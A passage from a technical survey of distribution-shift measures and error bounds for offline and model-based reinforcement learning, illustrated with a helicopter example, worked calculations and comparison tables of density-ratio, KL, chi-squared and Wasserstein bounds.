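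Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a short proof that the coefficient for state-action pairs is never larger than the one for trajectories. The probability of passing through a pair is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that contain it, and a ratio of two sums cannot exceed the largest ratio between matching terms. They study learning rewards from data that give only the total score of each trajectory, as when a language model is graded only on its final answer. They prove that coverage of pairs is enough even for such data. A reward model fitted to the totals has an error of order H^(3/2)·√(C·ln(M/δ)/n) under a new policy, where M is the number of candidate reward models and C is the coefficient for pairs. A planner that has to learn its reward function along with the dynamics can therefore use total scores, though its error bound is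 larger by a power of H.

Counting pairs helps only to the extent that different action sequences lead back to the same states. If the system branches like a tree, with every action sequence ending in its own state, then for any training distribution some policy has a coefficient that grows exponentially with H, even for pairs. Real systems lie between the tree and the single state. Jiang and Xie cite a class of systems in which each transition probability is an inner product of two vectors of length d, one computed from the state and action and the other from the next state. In this class, a single training distribution can keep C at or below d times the number of actions for every policy.

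The largest ratio also depends on the choice of state. If the outcome in the one-state example depended on the last three actions, a correct model would need all three as input, and the largest ratio would be 8 instead of 2. The helicopter whose controls act one step late has a similar problem. Adding the previous action to its state fixes the misspecification, but the data must then cover more combinations of states and actions.

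### Covering one policy or all of them

Flying each new policy is often too dangerous or expensive, in which case the engineer has to remove C(π^) from the guarantee without new data. One way is to require data that cover every policy the optimiser might return, but no recordings of reasonable size can do this in a system like the tree. The other is to change the optimiser so that it relies less on predictions supported by little data. This approach, called pessimism, only requires coverage of the policy π' that one wants to match.

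A choice between two options with unknown average payoffs between 0 and 1 shows why. Suppose option A has paid 0.8 on average over 10,000 trials, and option B has paid 1 in each of four trials. Choosing the higher observed average selects B, but an option that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise would also pay 1 in all four trials one time in sixteen. By Hoeffding's inequality, 95 per cent lower limits on the true averages are about 0.79 for A and 0.32 for B, so choosing the highest lower limit selects A. If both limits hold, the loss compared with the best option is at most the distance between that option's true average and its own lower limit, and errors in estimating the other options don't affect this bound.

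For dynamics models the same idea works with a set of plausible models. Keep every candidate whose log-likelihood on the recordings is within ln(2N/δ) of the highest. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains T*, and every model M in it satisfies

E_P[D_H²(T*, M)] ≤ 3·ln(2N/δ)/n

T* stays in the retained set because the expected likelihood ratio of any candidate to T* is at most 1, so Markov's inequality makes it unlikely that any candidate's likelihood exceeds that of T* by more than the margin. The square-root argument behind the maximum likelihood guarantee also gives the distance bound, which the margin makes 50% larger.

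Now score each policy by its lowest predicted return over the set, and let π^ be the policy with the highest score. Since T* is in the set, the real return of π^ is at least its score, which is at least the score of π'. The model that gave π' its score is close to T* on the training distribution, so by the simulation lemma

J(π^) ≥ J(π') − (γ·r_max/(1 − γ)²) · √(3·C(π')·ln(2N/δ)/n)

C(π^) no longer appears in the bound and may even be infinite. With a million candidate models, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, C(π') = 2 and 100 million transitions, the shortfall is at most about 10 out of 100. If the policy is instead optimised against the single most likely model, with C(π^) = 200, the bound is 89.

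Jiang and Xie make this argument for value functions, which predict returns directly. They point out that one cannot directly subtract a penalty proportional to √C(π) from each predicted return, because C(π) depends on the unknown physics. Using the set of plausible models imposes the penalty without computing it. Their value-function version also assumes that the class of value functions is closed under the update that defines the value function for π'. Without this assumption, fitted value functions can diverge even with unlimited data and a class that contains the correct value function. The likelihood argument above assumes only that T* is one of the candidates.

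The worst plausible model for every policy is hard to compute. MOReL approximates it with less computation by sending unknown state-action pairs to a halt state. Like any pessimistic method, it can miss good policies that the data do not cover. Consistent with this, Santos and colleagues found in experiments that two algorithms that learn from fixed data performed better when the data were both varied and close to what a good policy would do.

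### Misspecification amplification

Every guarantee above that includes a sample size assumes that T* is in the model class. When it is not, C multiplies an error that more data cannot reduce. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for regression, where a model f(x) predicts a number f*(x), such as the helicopter's next altitude. They assume that some model in the class is within ε of f* at every x, so its average squared error is at most ε² under any deployment distribution. Even with unlimited training data, least squares can choose a different model whose average squared error in deployment is almost C·ε².

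Amortila and colleagues' construction needs only two models. Take ε = 1 cm and C = 100. The good model is off by 1 cm everywhere. The bad model is perfect on 99 per cent of the training distribution and off by slightly less than 10 cm on the remaining 1 per cent. Both have an average squared error of about 1 cm² in training, but the bad model's is slightly lower, so least squares selects it. If deployment takes place entirely inside that 1 per cent, the density ratio there is 100 and the bad model's average squared error is almost 100 cm². They call this misspecification amplification. It also applies to maximum likelihood with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, which is equivalent to least squares.

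The general bound for least squares has two terms, of order C·ε² and C·ln(N)/n. The second reflects a smaller effective sample size, and no method can improve on it in general. Amortila and colleagues avoid the first with disagreement-based regression, which compares models in pairs and counts their squared errors only at points where the two predictions differ by at least 3ε. It selects the model whose largest excess error in these comparisons is smallest.

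In the example, the two models differ by about one centimetre on most of the data, so those points do not count. They differ by at least nine centimetres on the other 1 per cent, where the bad model loses clearly. In general, the error in deployment is at most

17·ε² + (a constant)·C·ln(N/δ)/n

Most of the 17 comes from the points that the comparison ignores, where the selected model can be wrong by up to 4ε. In the helicopter example, the limit is 17 cm² instead of 100 cm². The guarantee is better than that of least squares only when C is well above 17, although a variant with a slower second term lowers the constant to 10. Another version does not require knowing ε.

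The method is not yet practical. Its filter makes the objective discontinuous in the model, and Amortila and colleagues say that the optimisation does not appear tractable. It also makes the strong assumption that some model in the class is nearly right at every point. If the best model is only accurate on average under P, every method that returns a member of the class can suffer the amplification, as happens when the class contains only the bad model. Earlier lower bounds show that amplification is also unavoidable for planning under a weaker coverage requirement, where the coefficient measures coverage only for the errors that a given class can make.

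The same weakness affects Ross and Bagnell's theorem. Collecting data with the learned policies removes C(π^) from the bound, but the error of the best model in the class is still multiplied by C(π').

### Unknown, huge or infinite

A coefficient that depends on Q is hard to know before deployment, because Q depends on how the real system responds to the new policy, which is what the engineer is trying to learn. Simulating the policy in T^ gives an estimate of the occupancy, but the estimate is reliable only where T^ is accurate. Santos and colleagues complain that the older coefficients, which take a maximum over all policies, are hard to interpret. These coefficients depend on every state that any policy can reach, so they are little help in deciding which data to collect.

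Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating density ratios before deployment and not deploying when coverage looks poor. That is sensible, but recorded data can give only a lower bound on the largest ratio, C. Suppose the new controller spends 1 per cent of its time in a region that contains none of a million independent recorded pairs. With 95 per cent confidence, the region's probability under P is below 3 in a million, so C is at least 3,300.

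Even mild shifts produce large coefficients when the state has many dimensions. If a shift raises the density of each of 25 independent coordinates by up to 20 per cent, the coefficient is 1.2^25, or about 95. With a training error of 0.001, the bound on deployment error is then almost 0.1.

C is at least e^KL, so it is infinite whenever KL(Q||P) is, and it can be infinite when KL is tiny, as with the helicopter that hovers a millimetre higher. Steier notes that when the coefficient is infinite, reliable improvement from fixed data is impossible without further assumptions. For a bounded loss, an infinite C can still overstate the danger. Choose a threshold c and treat the pairs with a density ratio above c as uncovered:

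E_Q[ℓ] ≤ c · E_P[ℓ] + B · Q(dQ/dP > c)

For the controller that hovers 45 centimetres higher, with a training error of 0.001 and B = 1, the best threshold is about 4.7. The ratio exceeds this threshold for 0.06 per cent of the controller's time in deployment, so the bound is 0.0053. This is close to the 0.0048 from the best Rényi order and far below the 0.038 from the two-coin bound. The engineer still has to know how often the new controller will meet rarely recorded situations, but not the worst ratio among them.

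## Measures that use the model class or the geometry of the state space

Suppose a system's state is a single number x, and its next state is a·x plus random noise. An engineer knows this form but not the coefficient a, and estimates it from recorded states that follow a standard Gaussian distribution. In use, the system is always at x = 5. Q then puts all its probability on a point that has probability zero under P. KL(Q||P), every Rényi divergence and the concentration coefficient are infinite, and the total variation is 1, so the density-based bounds guarantee nothing.

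The model still works. If the estimate is â, the predicted average next state is off by (â − a)·x, and the squared error is (â − a)²·x². Its average in training is (â − a)², because x² averages 1 there, and in use it is 25·(â − a)². The error in use is therefore exactly 25 times the training error, whatever the value of â. With 10,000 independent recordings and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average squared error of a least-squares fit is about 0.000001 in training. At x = 5 the typical prediction error is then 0.005. (These errors are distances from the true average next state. The noise adds the same 0.01 to the measured squared error in both places.)

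Density-based measures compare how often each point occurs under P and Q. They don't account for the linear form, which makes the error at x = 5 five times the error at x = 1.

### Ratios of second moments

The same reasoning covers linear systems with many state variables and controls. Let the vector x contain the state and the action, let the true next state be W*·x plus noise, and let W be the fitted matrix. The second-moment matrices are Σ_P = E_P[x·xᵀ] and Σ_Q = E_Q[x·xᵀ]. For one coordinate of the next state, let v be the difference between the corresponding rows of W and W*. The mean squared error in that coordinate is vᵀΣ_P v in training and vᵀΣ_Q v in use. Adding up the coordinates gives, for every W,

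E_Q[‖(W − W*)x‖²] ≤ Λ · E_P[‖(W − W*)x‖²], where Λ = max over v of (vᵀΣ_Q v)/(vᵀΣ_P v)

Λ is the largest generalised eigenvalue of Σ_Q and Σ_P, meaning the largest λ for which Σ_Q v = λ·Σ_P v has a non-zero solution v. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) calls it the relative condition number. It never exceeds the largest density ratio C, because vᵀΣ_Q v is the average of (v·x)² under Q, which is at most C times the average under P.

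Suppose a helicopter's only state is its height relative to the hover point, with variance 1. The expert sets the control to −0.5 times the state plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. A new controller uses −0.6 with the same noise, and we assume the variance of the state doesn't change. The density ratio is unbounded, because at any nonzero state the two controllers' outputs are Gaussians with the same variance but different means. Λ is only 2.6. If the noise in both controllers shrinks to 0.01, Λ rises to 102. With no noise, Λ is infinite, because the recorded control is always exactly −0.5 times the state and no regression can separate the effect of the control from the effect of the state.

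The argument also holds for dynamics that are non-linear in the state if the model has the form W·φ(s, a), where φ is a known list of non-linear functions and φ(s, a) replaces x. Uehara and Sun extend it to some systems in which the engineer must also learn φ. Their guarantee depends on the ratio under the true φ, but also on the largest ratio of action probabilities between the two policies, which can again be infinite for controllers without noise.

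Λ depends on Q, which the engineer may not know yet. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, give a measure of uncertainty at each single point that needs only the recordings. For a linear fit with Gaussian noise of standard deviation ζ, the L1 distance between T* and T^ at (s, a) is, with high probability, at most

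(β/ζ) · √(φᵀ · Σ_n⁻¹ · φ)

where Σ_n adds up φ·φᵀ over the n recorded pairs, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and β grows slowly with n. In the opening example the square root is about |x|/√n, so the uncertainty at x = 5 is five times that at x = 1. A planner can subtract a penalty in proportion to this quantity at every simulated step.

Chang and colleagues tested such a penalty on a simulated humanoid robot. They had 100 state-action pairs from an expert and a million transitions from a policy that scored less than half as much as the expert. Their method imitated the expert, while behaviour cloning failed. The experiment supports the penalty more than the formula, because they measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, and the linear theory does not apply to those networks.

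### Flights longer than the recorded ones

Recordings are often shorter than the flights an engineer wants to predict. Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Learning from many trajectories*, study this problem for linear regression on m independent trajectories of T steps each, with n-dimensional states. They average the squared error over a new trajectory of T' steps. Fitting a linear dynamics model is the special case in which the regression predicts the next state.

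If m is at least a constant multiple of n and T' is at most T, the error is proportional to n/(m·T). This is the rate for m·T independent examples, so the dependence between consecutive moments of a flight increases the error by at most a constant factor. For longer test flights, the upper bound is multiplied by the largest generalised eigenvalue of the average second-moment matrices over T' and T steps.

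That factor depends on the dynamics. Suppose the state starts at zero and each next state is a times the current one plus unit-variance noise. When the flight length doubles from 50 to 100 steps, the ratio of average second moments is 1.05 for a = 0.9 and 1.98 for a = 1. For a = 1.1 it is about 6,900, because the state grows exponentially. At a = 1 the density ratio is infinite, since the longer flights have heavier tails, but the error only roughly doubles.

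Tu and colleagues prove that the factor is T'/T, up to a constant that depends on the system, when the state does not grow exponentially and two technical conditions hold. Without assumptions of this kind, the error can be arbitrarily large. An engineer who can record 5,000 steps and needs 100-step predictions therefore gets an error bound half as large from 50 flights of 100 steps as from 100 flights of 50, provided 50 flights are enough for the dimension n.

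With fewer flights than dimensions, the error can be larger by a factor of about n/m even when T' equals T. Longer flights alone cannot help. In the extreme case where a system stays in its random starting state, seven flights supply only seven distinct inputs however long they last, which is too few to determine a linear map on 21 dimensions.

Tu and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match these rates, but for a regression whose measurement noise is independent of the noise that moves the state. In a dynamics model the two are the same noise, so the lower bounds do not show that a fitted dynamics model's error must be this large. The upper bounds still apply to it.

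### The worst ratio over the model class

Uehara and Sun's model-based coefficient applies the idea to any class of models. Let Q be the occupancy of the policy π' that the engineer wants to match. Then

C†(π') = max over M in the class of E_Q[TV(M, T*)²] / E_P[TV(M, T*)²]

where M ranges over the candidates other than T* itself. The density ratio bounds this coefficient, because for each M the numerator is at most C(π') times the denominator. The two are equal when the class contains every possible transition table for a finite system. One of those tables is wrong only at the pair with the largest density ratio, and its error grows by exactly that ratio.

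For smaller classes, C† can be far lower. Suppose the engineer knows the helicopter's physics except for a steady wind, which adds the same unknown drift to every next state. A wrong estimate of the wind causes the same error at every state, so C† is 1 even if Q and P do not overlap. In the opening example with Gaussian noise, C† is 25. Models close to the truth attain this ratio, but it is smaller for models far from the truth because total variation cannot exceed 1.

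C† grows with the size of the model class. If the engineer in the opening example fits a polynomial, the largest ratio of squared errors at x = 5 is 26 for a straight line with an unknown intercept, 314 for a quadratic and 2,331 for a cubic, and it grows without limit as the degree rises. If a class is flexible enough to change its predictions at x = 5 without changing them near 0, C† is infinite, as the density ratio is. Large neural networks may be closer to this case than to the straight line.

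The coefficient replaces C(π') in the guarantee for pessimistic planning, in which the planner scores each policy by its worst return over the plausible models. By Jensen's inequality and the definition of C†, a plausible model M satisfies

E_Q[TV(M, T*)] ≤ √(C†(π') · E_P[TV(M, T*)²])

and the maximum likelihood argument already limits the average on the right. With a million candidates, γ = 0.99 and 100 million transitions, the shortfall was at most about 10 points out of 100 for a density ratio of 2. For C† = 25 it is at most about 36, in a case where the density ratio may be infinite.

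Uehara and Sun also consider factored systems, in which each state variable depends only on the action and a few of the previous state variables, called its parents. Their theorem replaces the density ratio over all the variables with the largest ratio over any one set of parents together with the action. The earlier shift raised the density of each of 25 independent coordinates by up to 20 per cent, giving a full ratio of 95. If 21 of those coordinates are state variables with two parents each, and the other four are the controls, the ratio falls to 1.2^6, or about 3. The theorem also multiplies by the number of state variables, so the gain here is small. The gain is greater in larger systems, because the full ratio grows exponentially with the number of variables while the extra factor grows linearly.

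All of this requires T* to be in the model class. If it is not, C† gives no information about the error of the best available model, and misspecification amplification can affect that error, as it does the density ratio.

### Averaging over plausible models

C† is a worst-case measure that takes a maximum over models, so a single unusual model can make it very large. A Bayesian analysis instead updates a prior distribution over models with the recordings and averages over the resulting posterior distribution.

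The averaged ratio can be much smaller than the worst ratio. It can never be larger, because a ratio of two averages lies between the smallest and largest of the individual ratios. In the earlier example, the expert spent 0.1 per cent of the time in a region where the new controller spends 20 per cent. Suppose the posterior gives 99 per cent of its weight to models whose squared error is 0.01 everywhere, and 1 per cent to models whose squared error is 1 in that region and 0 elsewhere. The worst ratio is 200, while the average squared error is 0.0119 under Q and 0.0099 under P, a ratio of 1.2.

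Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, compare a robust coverage ratio, based on the worst plausible model, with a Bayesian one. They find that the robust ratio can grow without limit, while posterior averaging keeps the Bayesian ratio bounded. Their example of a strict improvement is a choice between two options over 100 rounds. The recorded data cover only the first option, which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability.

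A planner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always picks the first option. Ni and colleagues' Bayesian planner instead trains on many models that disagree about the second option. It learns to try that option briefly and then keep whichever gives more reward. The planner loses a little during the trial if the second option is worse, but gains a lot if it is better.

This advantage comes from learning during deployment. The Bayesian ratio can be finite even when the recordings are uninformative. If the second option's payoff rate has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the average squared error of the best guess is 1/12, however many times the engineer records the first option. The guarantee also holds on average over systems drawn from the prior, so it may not hold for the one real system. Uehara and Sun accept the same trade-off in their Bayesian method, which draws a new model from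 the posterior each time it improves the policy. The models' predictions are similar where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so the optimiser cannot keep exploiting one model's mistakes.

Ni and colleagues' method was competitive with the leading penalised methods across 33 benchmark data sets and set new best results on 7. It did best when the data came from poor policies, or from mediocre ones with moderate coverage. It routinely simulated 64 to 512 steps, where most methods stop at 20 or fewer, and it cut a simulation short when the models' predictions differed too much. The experiments used a small ensemble of neural networks instead of the posterior, so the results are good evidence for dropping the penalty but little evidence about the size of the Bayesian ratio.

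### Distance in place of probability

A different kind of measure uses the distance between states. Think of P and Q as two piles of sand. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W1(Q, P), is the smallest average distance that anyone has to move the sand to turn one pile into the other. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity with constant L. Then

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + L · W1(Q, P)

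The proof pairs each deployment point x with the training point x' whose probability mass is moved to x. The loss at x exceeds the loss at x' by at most L times the distance between them, and averaging over the pairs gives the bound. No bound that uses only L and W1 can have a smaller shift term, because W1 equals the largest difference between a function's averages under Q and P, over all functions with L = 1 (Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality).

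W1 can stay finite even when the distributions do not overlap. If a model is trained on hovering at 10 metres and tested at 30, W1 is 20 metres. If it is tested only a millimetre higher than in training, W1 is a millimetre, although the concentration coefficient is infinite. In the opening example, the absolute error |â − a|·|x| has Lipschitz constant L = |â − a|, so the bound is 5.8·|â − a|, while the true error is 5·|â − a|. As Chen and colleagues note, though, W1 is infinite when one of the distributions has such heavy tails that its mean is infinite. Physical limits on a machine's states usually rule that out.

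L is hard to determine because it describes how the model's unknown error varies from place to place. An engineer can compute or limit how fast the model's predictions change, but the error also depends on how fast T* changes. The sum of the two rates is a valid L, but it is usually far too large. For example, if the next height rises by one metre for each metre of current height, both in the model and in reality, the sum is 2. The bound then allows an error of 40 metres for a move of 20 metres, even though the model may be nearly perfect.

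Chen and Xia treat the two rates separately. When prediction error is measured as a distance, their bound adds two terms to the training error. The first is the model's Lipschitz constant times a version of the transport distance, and the second is the average difference between the outcomes at paired training and deployment points. For a dynamics model, the second term is positive even when the physics is unchanged, because the next state depends on the current state. Estimating this term requires recorded next states from deployment.

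Chen and Xia estimated both terms on real data, including a task of predicting the heat stability of enzymes. Across 120 unseen enzyme families, the bound was mostly just above the measured error. For images, it was much looser but still followed the trend. In both cases, they calculated the bound using labelled data from the new conditions, which an engineer does not have before the first flight.

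Even W1 is hard to estimate from samples. Two samples from the same distribution usually have a nonzero W1 distance between them, and in d dimensions this spurious distance shrinks only as N^(−1/d) with the sample size N. In 25 dimensions, halving it requires about 34 million times as much data. Chen and Xia measure the spurious distance by splitting each sample in half and comparing the halves, then subtract it from the estimate. In their tests on Gaussians in 70 dimensions, the corrected estimate was accurate.

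One can avoid the unknown L by applying the inequality to the reward, whose formula the engineer often knows. Fan and Ramadge show that if the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance, the returns of two occupancies differ by at most L_r·W1/(1 − γ). One must then bound the distance between the real and simulated occupancies, and errors accumulate in this distance.

### How distances grow over many steps

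Asadi and colleagues assume that the model's one-step prediction is within a Wasserstein distance Δ of the truth at every state and action. Let K be a number such that one step of the model moves two distributions of states at most K times as far apart as they were. If the simulated and real distributions are already a distance D apart, then after another step they are at most K·D + Δ apart. After n steps with a fixed sequence of actions, the distance is therefore at most

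Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

The same argument works with the real system's constant, so K can be the smaller of the model's constant and the system's. For a one-step error of one millimetre and a 400-step flight, the bound is 10 centimetres for K = 0.99, 40 centimetres for K = 1, 5.25 metres for K = 1.01 and about 6,000 kilometres for K = 1.05. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so the error can actually grow exponentially when K is above 1.

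The corresponding bound for returns is γ·L_r·Δ/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)), which requires γK to be below 1. At γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying L_r·Δ is 9,900 for K = 1, as in the simulation lemma, and about 910 for K = 0.9. If the value function is smooth, the simulation lemma can be stated without total variation, and K largely determines whether the value function is smooth.

An engineer can force the learned model to have a small K, for example by limiting a neural network's weights. But if small disturbances tip the real helicopter over, a model that always damps them cannot be within Δ of the real dynamics everywhere, so the bound no longer applies. Stabilising feedback helps more, because K then describes the helicopter and its controller together and can be below 1 even when the helicopter alone is unstable.

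### The assumption that the data cannot check

All these measures extrapolate from the data by assuming something about the true dynamics outside it. The ratio of second moments assumes that the dynamics are linear in known features, and the model-based coefficient assumes that the model class contains T*. A Bayesian ratio relies on the prior, and a Wasserstein bound relies on L.

Suppose the true next state in the opening example contains an extra term, 0.001·x³. The best straight-line fit under P then has an average squared error of 0.000006, far below the noise variance of 0.01. At x = 5 the squared error is 0.0121, about 2,000 times the training error, compared with 25 times without the cubic term. With fewer than about 7,000 recordings, the estimated cubic coefficient would usually be within two standard errors of zero, and the engineer would have no reason to doubt the straight line.

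More recordings would eventually reveal that term, because it also bends the curve near zero, but they would not reveal a control surface that hits its mechanical stop at x = 4.5. A standard Gaussian exceeds 4.5 in absolute value about seven times in a million. If no recorded x exceeds 4, systems with and without the stop produce exactly the same data, and every measure in the linear family still gives a factor of 25.

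An engineer can test the assumption at the edge of the data by fitting the model to states between −2 and 2 and checking it on states between 2 and 3. This test can refute the assumed form, but passing it shows only that the form holds as far as 3. The guarantee at x = 5 is therefore only as strong as the engineer's knowledge, from outside the recordings, of how rotors, air and control surfaces behave.

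## The bounds compared on one example and against experiments

Suppose the expert spent 1 per cent of the recorded time close to the ground, and the new controller spends 20 per cent of its time there. The shift is milder than in the earlier region example, where the expert's share was 0.1 per cent. Within each region, near the ground or away from it, the two controllers visit the same situations in the same proportions. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and the learned model's loss is 0.1 near the ground and 0 elsewhere. Its training error is 0.01 · 0.1 = 0.001, and its deployment error is 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02.

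The density ratio is 0.2/0.01 = 20 near the ground and 0.8/0.99 = 0.81 elsewhere. The measures of shift follow from these two numbers:

TV(Q, P) = 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19

KL(Q||P) = 0.2·ln 20 + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.99) = 0.599 − 0.170 = 0.429 nats

χ²(Q||P) = 0.19²/0.01 + 0.19²/0.99 = 3.61 + 0.04 = 3.65

C = 20

The first column of numbers below gives the limits an engineer can calculate from the training error and one of these measures, without knowing where the model goes wrong. The other two columns change the example. In one, the model also has a loss of 0.01 away from the ground, which raises the training error to 0.0109. In the other, the expert never flew near the ground.

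| | Example as stated | Loss of 0.01 elsewhere | Region never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deployment error | 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.02 |
| Largest ratio | 0.02 | 0.218 | no bound |
| Chi-squared, from the training error alone | 0.061 | 0.209 | no bound |
| Two-coin KL bound | 0.113 | 0.205 | no bound |
| Total variation | 0.191 | 0.201 | 0.2 |
| Square-root (sub-Gaussian) KL bound | 0.464 | 0.474 | no bound |
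| Chi-squared, with the measured variance of the loss | 0.02 | 0.028 | no bound |

The limits in the first column differ by a factor of 23. The largest-ratio bound is exact here because all of the model's training error lies where the ratio is largest. The two-coin bound has to allow for a worse case, in which the model is always wrong on a set that the expert visited 0.1 per cent of the time and the new controller visits 11.3 per cent of the time. A KL divergence of 0.429 nats permits that difference in visits, but a largest ratio of 20 does not.

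Most of the remaining gap comes from not knowing how big the loss can get. Suppose the engineer also knows that the loss never exceeds 0.1. Dividing the loss by 0.1 gives a loss that is either 0 or 1, with a training error of 0.01. The chi-squared, two-coin and total variation bounds then all give 0.2 on the rescaled loss, or 0.02 on the original one, which is exact. Only the square-root bound stays loose, at 0.047 on the original scale. Using the measured variance also makes the chi-squared bound exact, without a known maximum. The loss is 0.1 on 1 per cent of the recordings, so its variance is 0.000099.

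### How fragile the ranking is

The second column includes a small background error, since no fitted model is perfect away from the rare region. The largest-ratio bound multiplies all of the training error by 20, including the part that does not grow in deployment, so it goes from the best bound to nearly the worst. Given only the training error, four of the five bounds are between 0.20 and 0.22, about seven times the true value. The chi-squared bound with the measured variance is still exact, but only because the loss takes a single value in each region. If the loss varied within each region with a standard deviation of 0.05, this bound would rise to 0.108.

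In the last column, KL(Q||P), the chi-squared divergence and the largest ratio are all infinite. The total variation is 0.2 and the training error is 0, so the total variation bound is 0.2, ten times the actual error. Nothing tighter is available without further assumptions. (The order-½ Rényi divergence is also finite here and gives the same 0.2.)

The multiplying bounds become hard to use with limited data well before the ratio becomes infinite. Suppose the expert's share near the ground is 1 in 10,000. The ratio is 2,000 and the true training error is 0.00001, so the bound calculated from the true error is still 0.02. But in 10,000 independent recordings there is a 37 per cent chance that none comes from near the ground. If none does, the engineer measures a training error of zero and can be 95 per cent confident only that the true error is below 0.0003. Multiplied by 2,000, that allows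 a deployment error of 0.6, three times the total variation bound.

### Longer flights

So far, the loss has applied to a single state-action pair. If it applies to a whole flight, the engineer needs the divergence between whole trajectories. Suppose the rare event is an action, such as a hard turn, that the expert chose with probability 1 per cent at every step, whatever the state, and the new controller chooses with probability 20 per cent.

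Over ten steps the KL divergence adds up to 4.29 nats. The total variation rises to 0.80, because the expert makes no hard turn in 90 per cent of ten-step flights and the new controller makes none in only 11 per cent. The second moment of the ratio, 1 + χ², multiplies at each step and reaches 4.7 million. The largest ratio is 20^10, or about 10^13. If the turns don't affect which states come up, the pooled measures stay at their one-step values for a flight of any length.

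The horizon also matters in a way that no shift measure captures. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) studies models that predict a compressed code of the camera image, called a latent state. It shows that the learned dynamics amplify one-step errors over the horizon, much as in Asadi and colleagues' bound. The paper also isolates the error that arises when actions push the simulated state off the surface on which the training states lie, which is the latent-state equivalent of entering a region with no recordings. No error averaged over the training data can limit this part, and it mattered most in the paper's experiments.

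### What an engineer can estimate

The table shows how the measures differ in practice, including the two families that use the model class or the geometry of the state space.

| Measure | Finite when | How the shift enters the bound | Growth over H steps | Estimation before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | always, at most 1 | added to the training error | at most the sum of the per-step values, capped at 1 | upper limit from both policies and the recorded states |
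| KL | Q stays where P has probability, and its tails are not much heavier | added in the square-root bound; the two-coin bound shrinks slowly with the training error | per-step values add up exactly | per state, if both policies are known |
| Chi-squared and Rényi order 2 | as for KL, with stricter limits on the tails | multiplied, under a square root | 1 + χ² multiplies over independent steps | per state from the policies; the pooled value needs estimated density ratios |
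| Largest ratio | the density ratio has a ceiling | multiplied | per-step ratios multiply; the pooled ratio can stay small | no; recordings give only a lower limit |
| Ratio over the model class | can be finite without any overlap | multiplied | depends on the dynamics | for linear models, from the second moments of deployment inputs |
| Wasserstein distance | both distributions have finite means | added, times the Lipschitz constant L | as a power of the system's expansion factor K | distance from samples of both; L from outside knowledge |

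Policy KL is the easiest of these to obtain. An engineer who knows both policies in the hard-turn example can calculate 0.429 nats per state without flying anything. But bounding the divergence between occupancies from this figure gives a very loose result. At γ = 0.99 the discounted inequality allows a pooled KL divergence of up to 42.9 nats, a hundred times the actual value if the turns leave the states unchanged. The corresponding limit on total variation is 19, which is useless because total variation cannot exceed 1. The actual divergence between occupancies would give a guarantee, but it depends on how the real system responds.

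Counting visits does not solve this problem, because counts give only lower limits on the density-based measures and a guarantee needs upper limits. Among 10,000 independent recordings, about 100 will come from near the ground, which is enough to estimate the expert's share to within about a tenth of its value. A short test flight would show the new controller's share. But the resulting ratio of 20 depends on the two regions the engineer chose. Suppose that near the ground the new controller always stays within one tenth of the region, while the expert spread its visits evenly. The density ratio in that tenth is then 200, but the counts still give 20. By the data-processing inequality, grouping states into regions can lower each of the density-based measures but never raise it.

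### Model error as the policy changes

Janner and colleagues made an early measurement of how model error depends on divergence in their 2019 paper on model-based policy optimisation. They fitted a model to data from one policy, then kept optimising the policy without refitting the model. They plotted the model's loss on each intermediate policy against that policy's KL divergence from the one that had collected the data, and repeated this with different amounts of data. The loss rose with the divergence every time, but with more training data it started lower and rose more slowly.

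The second finding is evidence against bounds with an additive shift term. Janner and colleagues' worst-case analysis adds twice the total variation between the policies to the model's error, regardless of how much data the engineer has. The example behaves more like the measurements. A policy that spends a share q of its time near the ground has an error of 0.1·q. If a hundred times more data cut the loss there to 0.01, the error would be 0.01·q, so the slope in q would fall tenfold along with the training error. A bound that multiplies the training error follows this pattern.

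A tenfold fall is about what one should expect. For a system with finitely many states, Ni and colleagues quote a standard result that the total variation between the estimated and true transition laws at a recorded pair is at most a constant over √n, where n is the number of visits to that pair. Having a hundred times as many visits therefore lowers this bound by a factor of ten. The estimate is undefined for a pair with no visits.

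The measured slope has three weaknesses as a forecasting tool. It is specific to one model and one task, so the engineer has to measure it by running new policies in the real system. Janner and colleagues also measured it at a divergence of zero, where the policy has barely changed. Finally, their improved formula multiplies the slope by ε_π, a total variation, but their plots use KL. For small, smooth policy changes, KL is proportional to the square of the total variation, so the measured slope cannot be used directly in the formula.

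### Familiar parts in rare combinations

A shift can leave the distribution of every individual variable unchanged. Suppose two switches are always both on or both off in training, half the time each, while in deployment exactly one is on, each equally often. Each switch is on half the time in both cases, so the divergence for either switch alone is zero, but the divergence for the pair is infinite.

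Nam and colleagues built their benchmark, *AnyGoal*, around shifts of this kind. It has eight test tasks based on four simulated environments, with 400 recorded episodes per task. For each position, angle or motor command, at least 99 per cent of the test values must lie within the training range. The range test does not apply to angles that wrap around. At least 95 per cent of the values must also pass each of two further tests, one for distance from the training average and one for the density of nearby training data. All eight tasks passed. A separate density test on all the variables together then measured how rare the combinations were.

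Some of the models received the true physical state instead of images, so their errors can come only from the learned dynamics. The table gives results for one of them, a transformer. The error ratio is its one-step prediction error on the test task divided by its error on the training task. Success is the percentage of episodes in which a planner using the model reached its goal.

| Test task | Contact with the object | Error ratio | Success on the training task | Success on the test task |
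|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a bent route between two rooms | no | 0.05 | 100 | 100 |
| Steer around the block (Avoid-T) | no | 1.2 | 92.7 | 100 |
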